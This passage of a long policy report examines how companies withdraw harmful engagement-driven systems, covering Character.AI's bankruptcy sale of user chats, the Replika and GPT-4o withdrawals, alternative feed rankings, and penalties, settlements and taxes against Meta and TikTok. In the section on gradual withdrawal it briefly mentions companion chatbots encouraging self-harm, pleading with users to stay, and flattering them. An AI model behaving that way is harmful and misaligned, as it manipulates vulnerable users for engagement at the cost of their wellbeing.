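Legal pressure did contribute. Character.AI blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators put off investors. But according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the filings indicate that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

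### The sale of the chats

In bankruptcy, Character.AI's user conversations became an asset that could be sold. The company kept the app running and said it would shut it down if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could export their data or delete their accounts. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to tell users about the case through blog posts and links in the app rather than by mail, so people who had stopped using the app might easily miss the news.

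In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the data included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and risk scores the company had given users it flagged. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities.

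The attorneys general argued that the deal allowed the buyer to ignore Character.AI's privacy promises and keep chats that users wanted erased. The company's privacy policy had stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The states asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive information.

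Smirks and Pangs won the December bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer, but that adults' chats would transfer so that those users could continue with the same characters. The company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer and said that the new owner was committed to its safety and privacy standards. The court still has to approve the deal at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

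Adults who delete their accounts to keep their chats from the new owner will also lose their companions. Deleting a chat doesn't remove anything a model learned from it, which is one reason Jones wants the court to pause the sale. If the sale goes through, the bankruptcy won't shut the system down, because the new owner will have paid millions for an app that people use for two hours a day and will want to earn the money back.

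### Why some withdrawals lasted

Replika and OpenAI both reversed withdrawals that they had made without notice. The two withdrawals with notice lasted.

| Withdrawal | Who lost access | Notice | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role play, 2023 | All users of the feature | None | The same companion without it | Restored to existing users after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | None | GPT-5 | Partly restored within a day |
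| Character.AI's open-ended chat, 2025 | Under-18s, about 10% of users | 27 days, with a shrinking daily limit | Videos and stories | Lasted |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 0.1% of users on a given day | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth | Lasted |

Four cases can't prove that giving notice made the difference. The companies that gave notice were also taking something away from fewer people. In both reversals, customers had lost something they were paying for, whereas teenagers probably brought Character.AI little money.

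Users' familiarity with the replacement may also have mattered. Many had not tried GPT-5 when it first replaced GPT-4o, but by February they had had six months to compare the two. Most had switched by choice, though the need for a subscription to keep GPT-4o must have helped. By hastily restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI had in effect made its withdrawal gradual.

Italy's order pushed Replika into a sudden change that it later partly undid, whereas lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave Character.AI a strong reason not to give in when teenagers complained. Exporting chats probably made little difference to whether a withdrawal lasted, because users can't talk to a transcript. But it lets people keep a record of something that mattered to them, and it costs the company very little.

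### Gradual or immediate?

Advance notice gives people time to save their chats, try a substitute and tell a friend or a doctor what they are about to lose. It doesn't remove the sadness. In the British trial described earlier, sadness grew mainly in the last week, when people knew their daily access was ending. The drawback of waiting is that the chatbot keeps doing harm in the meantime, and new users keep getting attached to it.

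A simple model can show when each argument wins. Suppose that removing a chatbot without notice would cause S cases of serious distress, that every four weeks of notice halves that number, and that the chatbot causes h other serious cases for each week it stays in use. After T weeks of notice:

total cases = S × (1/2)^(T/4) + h × T

The table uses invented numbers, with S at 80.

| Weeks of notice | Total if the chatbot causes 2 cases a week | Total if it causes 15 cases a week |
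|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 48 | 100 |
| 8 | 36 | 140 |
| 12 | 34 | 190 |
| 16 | 37 | 245 |

About 12 weeks' notice is best for the less harmful chatbot, but every week of delay makes things worse with the more harmful one. Nobody has published the real numbers for any of these withdrawals. The benefit of notice is especially uncertain, because some people may spend the time campaigning and be just as distressed at the end. A company could measure that benefit by randomly assigning users two or eight weeks' notice, unless the chatbot was so dangerous that the longer wait would be unethical.

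The company can also close the old version to new users on the first day, so that nobody else becomes attached. Replika made a similar distinction when it restored the old companions only to people who already had them. For existing users, the company can immediately stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm or pleading with them to stay, and keep the rest of its personality for a few more weeks. This works badly if the harmful behaviour is spread through the whole personality, as flattery may be, because a less flattering GPT-4o might already feel like a different companion.

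The case for withdrawing a chatbot quickly is stronger for minors, because they are less able to judge the risk and a long phase-out leaves them exposed to a dangerous chatbot for longer. Character.AI's shrinking limit was a reasonable compromise for ordinary users, but 27 days is a long time for a teenager who is discussing suicide with a chatbot. The company could have ended such conversations immediately and put those users in touch with a person.

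Acting early reduces the conflict. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update in about a day partly because users had known that version for only a few days. When it withdrew GPT-4o that August, many users had been talking to the model for more than a year. A company that suspects a companion is harmful may want to wait for better evidence, but more people will become attached in the meantime, and removing the companion later will hurt them more.

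## What replacing the engagement objective costs

When a social network drops a harmful objective, only the choice and order of posts need to change. People keep their friends, messages and photographs, whereas users of a retired chatbot lose the thing they were attached to. The cost to the social network depends on what it ranks posts by instead.

| Alternative | What moves a post up the feed |
|---|---|
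| Chronological order | How recently someone posted it |
| Explicit choices | A match with topics, accounts or settings the user picked |
| Predicted survey answers | The chance that this user would call the post worth their time |
| Quality ratings | A score that is the same for every user |
| Bridging | Approval from people on both sides of a divide |

Strict chronological order needs no predictions. With the other four, a company can keep its old score and add a term:

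new score = engagement score + weight × new signal

The holiday photograph and the cycle-lane post from earlier scored 0.050 and 0.095 when a comment weighed 30. Suppose the user has a 60% chance of calling the photograph worth their time and a 30% chance of saying the same about the cycle-lane post. The photograph returns to the top if the new weight on this prediction is above 0.15. With a smaller weight, the company could truthfully say that it takes users' opinions into account, even though these two posts would stay in the same order.

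### Chronological order

The best-known test took place around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to show randomly chosen volunteers the newest posts first in their feeds for three months, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

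People who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Both groups were heavy users, but the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the other (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, puts the fall at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

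By the earlier estimate, 1% of users' time is worth about $631 million a quarter to Meta. Losing 10% to 20% would therefore cost $6.3 billion to $12.6 billion, or between 28% and 55% of its quarterly operating profit before the legal charge. That estimate is less reliable for such a large change, and the loss might not show up at first. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from their scrolling, according to findings quoted in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*. People who scroll past more unwanted posts probably see more adverts too, at least until they get fed up.

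In the 2020 study, Facebook users with the chronological feed saw fewer uncivil and hateful posts, and more posts from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Political attitudes didn't detectably change.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Meta's usual feeds used quality ratings as well as engagement, and that the chronological feed lost some of that protection. The rise in untrustworthy posts therefore doesn't show that ranking for engagement keeps them out. A company could restore the protection by filtering out untrustworthy sources before sorting posts by time.

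A chronological feed also rewards accounts for posting often. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a day and five publishers who each post 50 times, 83% of the posts come from the publishers. Limiting each account to a few posts a day would help, but the feed would no longer be strictly chronological.

A trial on X found a much smaller drop in engagement. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial relied on people's own reports of their use, whereas Meta measured time directly, so the results may differ less than they seem.

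The same trial suggests that withdrawing an objective doesn't undo all its effects. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A company that changes its ranking could ask users to review the accounts they followed on its recommendation.

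### Why optional feeds change so little

A company can avoid most of the cost by making the alternative optional, but it then loses most of the benefit too:

effect on the whole service = share of users who switch × effect on each of them

If 2% of users choose a feed with half as many hostile posts, and they are otherwise typical, users as a whole see 1% fewer hostile posts, and publishers still write for the other 98%.

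Uptake is usually about that low. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a few per cent of users at most use any ranking control beyond following accounts. Research from 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) found from internal data released in American lawsuits that optional safety tools at Meta and TikTok often reach fewer than 2% of minors. The highest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' trial, in which 24% of participants said they were already using X's chronological feed. The participants were active users, and X offered that feed in its own tab.

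Low uptake of an opt-in setting doesn't show that people prefer the default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document reporting that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were alike, about 65% of people wanted to see like counts enough to change a setting, fewer than 1% wanted to hide them that much, and the remaining third kept whatever they were given. A company could therefore reach many more people by making a safer feed the default rather than an option, though many would probably switch back.

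Companies can also make an alternative feed tiresome to use. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which means inferring things about each user from their data. The campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this requirement, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between sections. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day had to make the same choice at least 300 times a month. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) adds that the court accepted the group's argument that users who chose the other feed lost essential functions.

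A Dutch court ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed and make the option easy to find. Meta argued that European regulators should handle the matter, lost an appeal, and has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Since January 2026, Dutch users have been able to stay on a chronological feed of accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026). The share who do so would show how much inconvenience had kept users off that feed, but no figure appears to be public. Meta has also opposed draft EU guidelines that would require it to present profiled and non-profiled feeds equally, saying that the law contains no such rule.

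In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues that feeds should follow people's stated preferences by default. That would solve the problem of uptake, but someone who hasn't stated any preferences would have nothing to see. *Bonsai* (2025) explores feeds that people build by describing what they want. Software can now interpret such requests, but people who rarely press a "see less" button may not want to write a sentence either.

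A company can still learn from the few users who press the dislike button. Cunningham and colleagues report that people on Facebook used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, yet using a model to predict dislikes for everyone cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But organised groups report or block posts to bury their opponents, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

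### Surveys and quality ratings

Surveys can reach people who never open a settings menu. The company asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

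The predictions are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4% of the variation. That may be enough to improve millions of feeds on average, but the model will often be wrong about a particular person and post. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. People rarely give a post fewer than four points out of five, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it doesn't separate good posts from very good ones.

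A company can also choose a survey question to get the answers it wants. Former employees have claimed that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Even honest answers may be partisan, as Milli and colleagues found when they re-ranked Twitter feeds by users' stated preferences.

Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted whether people would keep using the service, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Better figures exist for quality ratings, which raters, software or simple rules assign to a post regardless of who sees it. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

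Facebook found the same pattern in reverse. It removed some quality ratings from the feeds of randomly chosen users, and removing the ratings that limited clickbait and pages full of adverts had the biggest effect. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Deciding what counts as quality is difficult. Few people will defend a page that exists only to show adverts, but rating political news gives the company power over what voters read. The gains in long-term use are also best documented for material that people click on and then regret. A beautifully made video that keeps someone up until two in the morning might still be rated highly for quality.

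### Bridging and less hostile feeds

Bridging ranks posts by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them, which avoids some of the arguments about quality. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans like one post, and 25% of each party like another. Ordinary ranking puts the first post ahead because its average is 31%, compared with 25% for the second. A bridging score could instead use the lower figure for each post, 2% and 25%, which would put the second post ahead.

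Platforms can also demote hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a browser extension for 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

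On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group with normal feeds. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no change in either.

The first version of the paper reported no significant effect on engagement, but engagement may still have fallen. People with the less hostile feed liked 4.15% of posts, about 16% less than the 4.96% in the comparison group, though the study was too small to rule out chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

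*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on computers. For up to six months, a browser extension showed them either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of them also demoted toxic posts. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fourth added reliable news, and the fifth added posts that challenged political stereotypes.

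| Average effect of the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' ratings of their experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

These losses are tiny compared with those from the chronological feeds, and X might gain. But the effect on hostility is also tiny, and wellbeing didn't change. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so there was roughly a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance even if there were no real effects. Three passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect on hostility. The effect is probably real, but it's unlikely to transform anyone's politics.

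The feed closest to pure bridging, which chose political posts that both parties would value, lowered time on X without significantly reducing hostility. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones cut hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant fall in users' ratings. Adding news reduced hostility about as much, but users liked their feeds less.

A company may not have to accept worse ratings. In the Bluesky trial mentioned earlier, one feed demoted toxic posts and people who posted extremely often. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with an engagement-based feed did, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). But the trial lasted eight weeks, and X's users might react differently because Bluesky's users lean left.

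Bridging has a political drawback that these measures don't capture. A report on one party's corruption may please only the other party, and a small minority's complaint may annoy almost everyone else. A feed that requires approval from both sides could hide either. Applying the bridging score only to quarrelsome posts would reduce this risk, but someone would have to decide which posts count as quarrelsome.

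### Permanent loss or transition cost?

A company that uses quality ratings to remove clickbait loses mostly during the transition, and may end up better off after a few months or years. Demoting hostile posts seems to cause little loss or gain, though nobody has published a test that lasted for years.

The drop in engagement from chronological order, by contrast, doesn't seem to fade. In one Facebook experiment, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016, and about five years later, people in it still saw 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

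Some of that loss might disappear if every company changed its feed at once. In the 2020 study, some people given the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok instead, where they couldn't have found an engagement-based feed if TikTok had changed too. Publishers also kept writing for the engagement-based feeds that everyone else saw. If a whole service changed its ranking, publishers would have a reason to write for the new one, which could make the feed more appealing or fill it with posts designed to game the new ranking.

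Another part of the loss may be permanent because it comes from removing the harmful use itself. If a new feed frees someone from an hour of scrolling that they regret, the company can't expect to recover that hour's revenue by waiting. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they measured, which is more than the 20% of time that Facebook lost in the 2020 study. But the two figures come from different groups of people, and nobody knows how much of the lost time users would have wanted back.

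## Fines, damages and taxes compared with the profits

If a company would permanently lose revenue by reducing the scrolling that users regret, it needs another reason to do it. A penalty can be that reason if it is large and likely enough.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the punishment they expect against what they stand to gain. By that reasoning, a company gains by withdrawing a harmful system when

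p × F + L > G

Here p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the amount, and L is its other expected losses from keeping the system running, such as users and staff who leave in disgust. G is the extra profit from continuing, which is much smaller than the company's total profit because a feed with a less harmful objective would still earn money.

Suppose a feature earns a company an extra $200 million a year, and there is a 50% chance that a court will order the company to pay $1 billion for it after a five-year case. The expected penalty is $500 million, which is more than the feature earns in a year but only half of what it earns before the case ends. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the five years of earnings are worth $758 million today and the expected penalty $310 million. The possible penalty would have to be about $2.4 billion for its expected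 value to match the earnings.

Appeals delay payment further and reduce the chance that a company pays at all, although courts often add interest to unpaid awards. Appeals can also postpone changes to the product. The five-year period for Meta's obligations in New Mexico stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond guaranteeing payment, PPC Land reports.

Insurance reduces what a company itself pays in damages. If an insurer pays 60% of a $1 billion award, the company pays $400 million, plus higher premiums later. But insurers usually exclude deliberate harm, and California doesn't let them cover punitive damages, so insurance matters most for awards for harm caused by ordinary carelessness.

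A penalty for past conduct doesn't by itself give a company a reason to withdraw a harmful system, because the company owes the money whether or not it keeps the system running. The penalty deters by making future penalties seem more likely or larger.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. Her lawsuit was the first to go to trial among thousands of similar ones in California's state courts.

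Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). They also argued that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks. Suing over the apps' design let them avoid Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

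The companies replied that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They cited medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social network.

The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, which it could be even if the abuse was one too. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They made Meta responsible for 70% of the total, so it owed $4.2 million and YouTube owed $1.8 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

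In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google had also said it would appeal.

Meta has since avoided a second verdict in that court. The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial either settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection for a trial involving two more began in October. Meta had just settled with one of them and settled with the other two days later, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district due for trial also settled with all four companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the companies, lists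 the next school district's trial for January 2027 in its *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026). A company can settle the cases it most expects to lose, so we can't use one verdict to estimate p for the rest.

### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

State governments can demand much more than one injured user can. Alabama sued TikTok in 2025, alleging that the company knew its personalised recommendations were addictive and harmful to children. TikTok settled in September 2026, just before the trial.

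TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach similar settlements within a set period (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). The total of $283.8 million is presumably the "up to $300 million" in other reports. Alabama has about 1.5% of the American population, so paying every state the guaranteed amount at the same rate per resident would cost TikTok nearly $7 billion.

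TikTok also has to change the app for teenagers in Alabama. It will shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m. and after two hours of use in a day, and prompt them to take a break after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. It will remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, make teenagers' accounts private by default, and strengthen its age checks and parental controls.

Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, though few are likely to, because people rarely change such settings. The two-hour limit should affect more of them, but teenagers averaged about 108 minutes a day in TikTok's earlier test of its screen-time prompt, so many would never reach it. The settlement restricts the heaviest use but leaves the ranking objective in place for everyone who stays under the limit.

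### The sums beside revenue

Meta reached a similar but larger settlement in August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. It agreed to pay 47 states and several territories, and to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. Reports of the total vary from $17 billion to $18 billion. According to Scientific American, Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of that over ten years, and a further $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and match that payment.

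The table compares these sums with Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which averaged $652 million a day.

| Case | Amount | Time Meta takes to earn it from adverts | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley's verdict, March 2026 | $4.2 million (Meta's share) | 9 minutes | Under appeal |
| New Mexico, harm to children, March and August 2026 | $942 million | 1.4 days | Meta says it will appeal |
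| Settlement with 47 states, August 2026 | $12.7 billion, or $18 billion with the conditional part | 19 or 28 days | Payable over ten years |
| New Mexico, privacy, October 2026 | $25 billion | 38 days | Meta says it will appeal |
| TikTok's settlement with Alabama, September 2026 | $100 million to $283.8 million | Does not apply | Settled |

The largest sum, the judge's $25 billion, comes from a case about privacy rather than addictive design. A New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 87 million profiles. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the jury counted over 43 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, so the maximum was about $215 billion. The $25 billion works out at roughly $580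 per violation. When a law sets a penalty for each violation, the method of counting can matter more than the seriousness of the harm, which makes the total penalty very hard for a company to predict.

Spreading a payment over time also makes it cheaper. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal annual instalments and discounts future money at 5% a year, the settlement costs it about $9.8 billion today. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the agreement, though the company may have calculated that figure differently. Each instalment would be $1.27 billion, about half of what Meta would lose in a year if people spent 1% less time on its apps.

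The conditional $5.3 billion is a clever attempt to deal with competition between the companies. A teenager whom Instagram cuts off after two hours can go to TikTok, unless TikTok has a limit too. Meta would pay more if its rivals joined in, but it would also lose fewer teenagers to them, and the states could now gain billions of dollars by pursuing those rivals. The weakness is that TikTok and YouTube would have to pay as well as accept restrictions, and either of them can block the arrangement by refusing.

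### What New Mexico is worth to Meta

A jury and a judge ordered Meta to pay $942 million for harm to children in New Mexico, which has just over two million people. The amount looks trivial compared with Meta's worldwide business, but the case covered only that state.

Meta doesn't appear to publish its revenue by state, so New Mexico's share has to be estimated. If 40% of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025 came from Americans, New Mexico, with about 0.6% of the American population, would account for just under $500 million, and probably less because its residents are poorer than average. By this estimate, the $942 million is about two years' revenue from everyone in the state, adults included.

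The amount Meta has to pay looks even larger compared with what it earns from the children in question. According to PPC Land, 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram in March 2024. At the lifetime value of $270 each given in Meta's 2018 email, they would be worth about $53 million in total, or one-eighteenth of what Meta has to pay. Even if a teenager is now worth several times as much, no company would knowingly accept a penalty this large in exchange for what these users bring in.

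New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $450 per resident. If every state won as much per resident, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion, or three-quarters of its 2025 revenue. The states that settled will get around $40 per resident, or nearly $60 if the conditional part is also paid. They accepted much less to avoid years of appeals and the risk of losing. Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

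### Thousands of cases and one share price

The combined cost of private lawsuits could also be large. The Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports more than 3,000 cases in the federal courts and about 3,300 in the consolidated California proceedings. If Meta had to pay $4.2 million in each of the 3,000 federal cases, the total would be $12.6 billion, or about $26 billion with the California cases included.

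Meta won't pay $4.2 million in every case. Some plaintiffs hardly used its apps, others will lose, and most of those who settle will probably accept less than Kaley won. But a school district could claim far more. Meta recorded a $2.4 billion legal charge in the second quarter of 2026. That would be about $380,000 for each of the 6,300 cases if it covered only them, but it may also cover other disputes.

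These sums are large enough to affect how Meta treats teenagers. At $270 each, the 12.7 million Americans who used Instagram as teenagers in 2022 would bring in about $3.4 billion over their lifetimes. Around 800 verdicts like Kaley's would cost Meta that much. If each teenager is now worth $1,000, it would take about 3,000 verdicts to cancel out the revenue.

Investors have seemed relaxed about these cases. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell by less than half a per cent after the New Mexico ruling in August. They rose by about 1% on the day Meta settled with the states. Meta had put the theoretical maximum in that case at $1.4 trillion in a court filing, though *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that legal experts considered that figure unlikely,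 if not impossible. *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (The News International, 2026) attributes the rise to the settlement, which ended that risk and left Meta's advertising model alone. In October, the shares rose by as much as 7% on the day of the $25 billion ruling, because Meta also reported higher revenue than investors had expected.

At August's share price Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a fall of half a per cent would be $7.6 billion, eight times the New Mexico judgment. Investors may have been allowing for similar rulings elsewhere, but shares often move that much on an ordinary day, so we can't conclude much from a fall of that size.

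Current penalties are big enough to make companies protect American teenagers, but far too small to make them give up engagement ranking for adults. Raffoul and colleagues estimated that Instagram earned $4 billion from American teenagers in 2022. If time limits and night-time closures cut that by a quarter, Meta would lose $1 billion a year, which it might well accept to avoid another round of lawsuits. Switching everyone to chronological feeds would cost it $25 billion to $50 billion a year by the earlier estimate. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta. Even if Meta paid that every year, it would lose less than half of what switching would cost at the low end of the estimate.

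### Taxing the adverts

A tax could reduce what a company gains from keeping a harmful system running, without anyone having to prove harm in court. In a 2019 New York Times article, the economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted digital adverts, at higher rates for larger companies, in the hope that companies would move to subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson went further in 2024, proposing a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They argued that advertising encourages companies to collect personal data and provoke strong emotions to hold people's attention.

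A tax on profits wouldn't affect the decision to push a feed harder, because whatever raises profit before tax also raises it after tax. A tax on revenue can affect it, because the company can't deduct its costs. With a revenue tax at rate t, pushing harder pays only if

(1 − t) × extra revenue > extra cost

In the earlier game between two companies, pushing a feed costs $1 million a day and wins 20 million hours from the rival, worth $2 million. A 50% tax on that $2 million would leave the company with $1 million, just enough to cover its cost. Any higher rate would end the prisoner's dilemma, because each company would do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

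A 50% tax would also make safety changes cheaper. If a change cut the time people spent on Meta's apps by 1%, the company would lose about $316 million a quarter after the tax, compared with $631 million now. With the tax, the change would be worth making if it saved Meta $400 million a quarter by preventing lawsuits and keeping users from leaving.

The most serious objection is that many changes to a feed cost almost nothing. Raising the weight on comments adds no cost to the right-hand side of the formula, so the company still gains at any tax rate below 100%. The tax would make the company less eager to buy computing power or pay video-makers, but the company would have no reason to change the ranking weights unless it also feared lawsuits or losing users.

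Subscriptions may not replace much advertising either. Meta earns about $69 a year from adverts for each daily user, or just under $6 a month, and would keep about half of that after the tax. If one user in ten would pay $6 a month, a subscription-only service would earn an average of 60 cents a month per user, compared with nearly $3 from taxed adverts alone. The company would earn most by selling an advert-free version to those willing to pay and showing adverts to everyone else. Poorer users would then be the most likely to keep the harmful feed.

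The tax would fall just as heavily on harmless adverts, such as a plumber's advert beside a search for leaking taps. The plumber would probably pay some of it, since Google already adds surcharges for advertisers in several countries with digital taxes. Companies seem less likely to show more adverts to make up the money, though this is a common fear. If a company already shows the most profitable number, adding more would drive away enough users to leave it worse off, with or without the tax.

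Digital taxes also face legal and political obstacles. Companies challenged Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising in court, and Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Maryland's rates run from 2.5% to 10%. Even a nationwide version would be a weak incentive, because at 10% the company still keeps nine-tenths of what an extra minute of use earns.

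A tax on time could discourage compulsive use more directly. In the earlier invented example of a feed with a million users, each hour of use earns 30 cents from adverts. If the government charged the company 35 cents for every hour a person used the feed after the first two each day, the company would lose 5 cents on each of those hours and would have a reason to let people stop. But the company would also owe the tax when someone spent three hours talking to family abroad, and the tax authority would need reliable records of how long each person used the app.

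## Legal powers to change or stop a system

A fine or a tax leaves the company to decide what, if anything, to change. Courts and regulators can sometimes order a change, but only if a law allows it and they can describe the change precisely enough to enforce it. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge found that Instagram and Facebook were harming the whole state but refused to order any change to how they rank posts.

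### The New Mexico ruling

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two stages. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct interfered with rights shared by the public.

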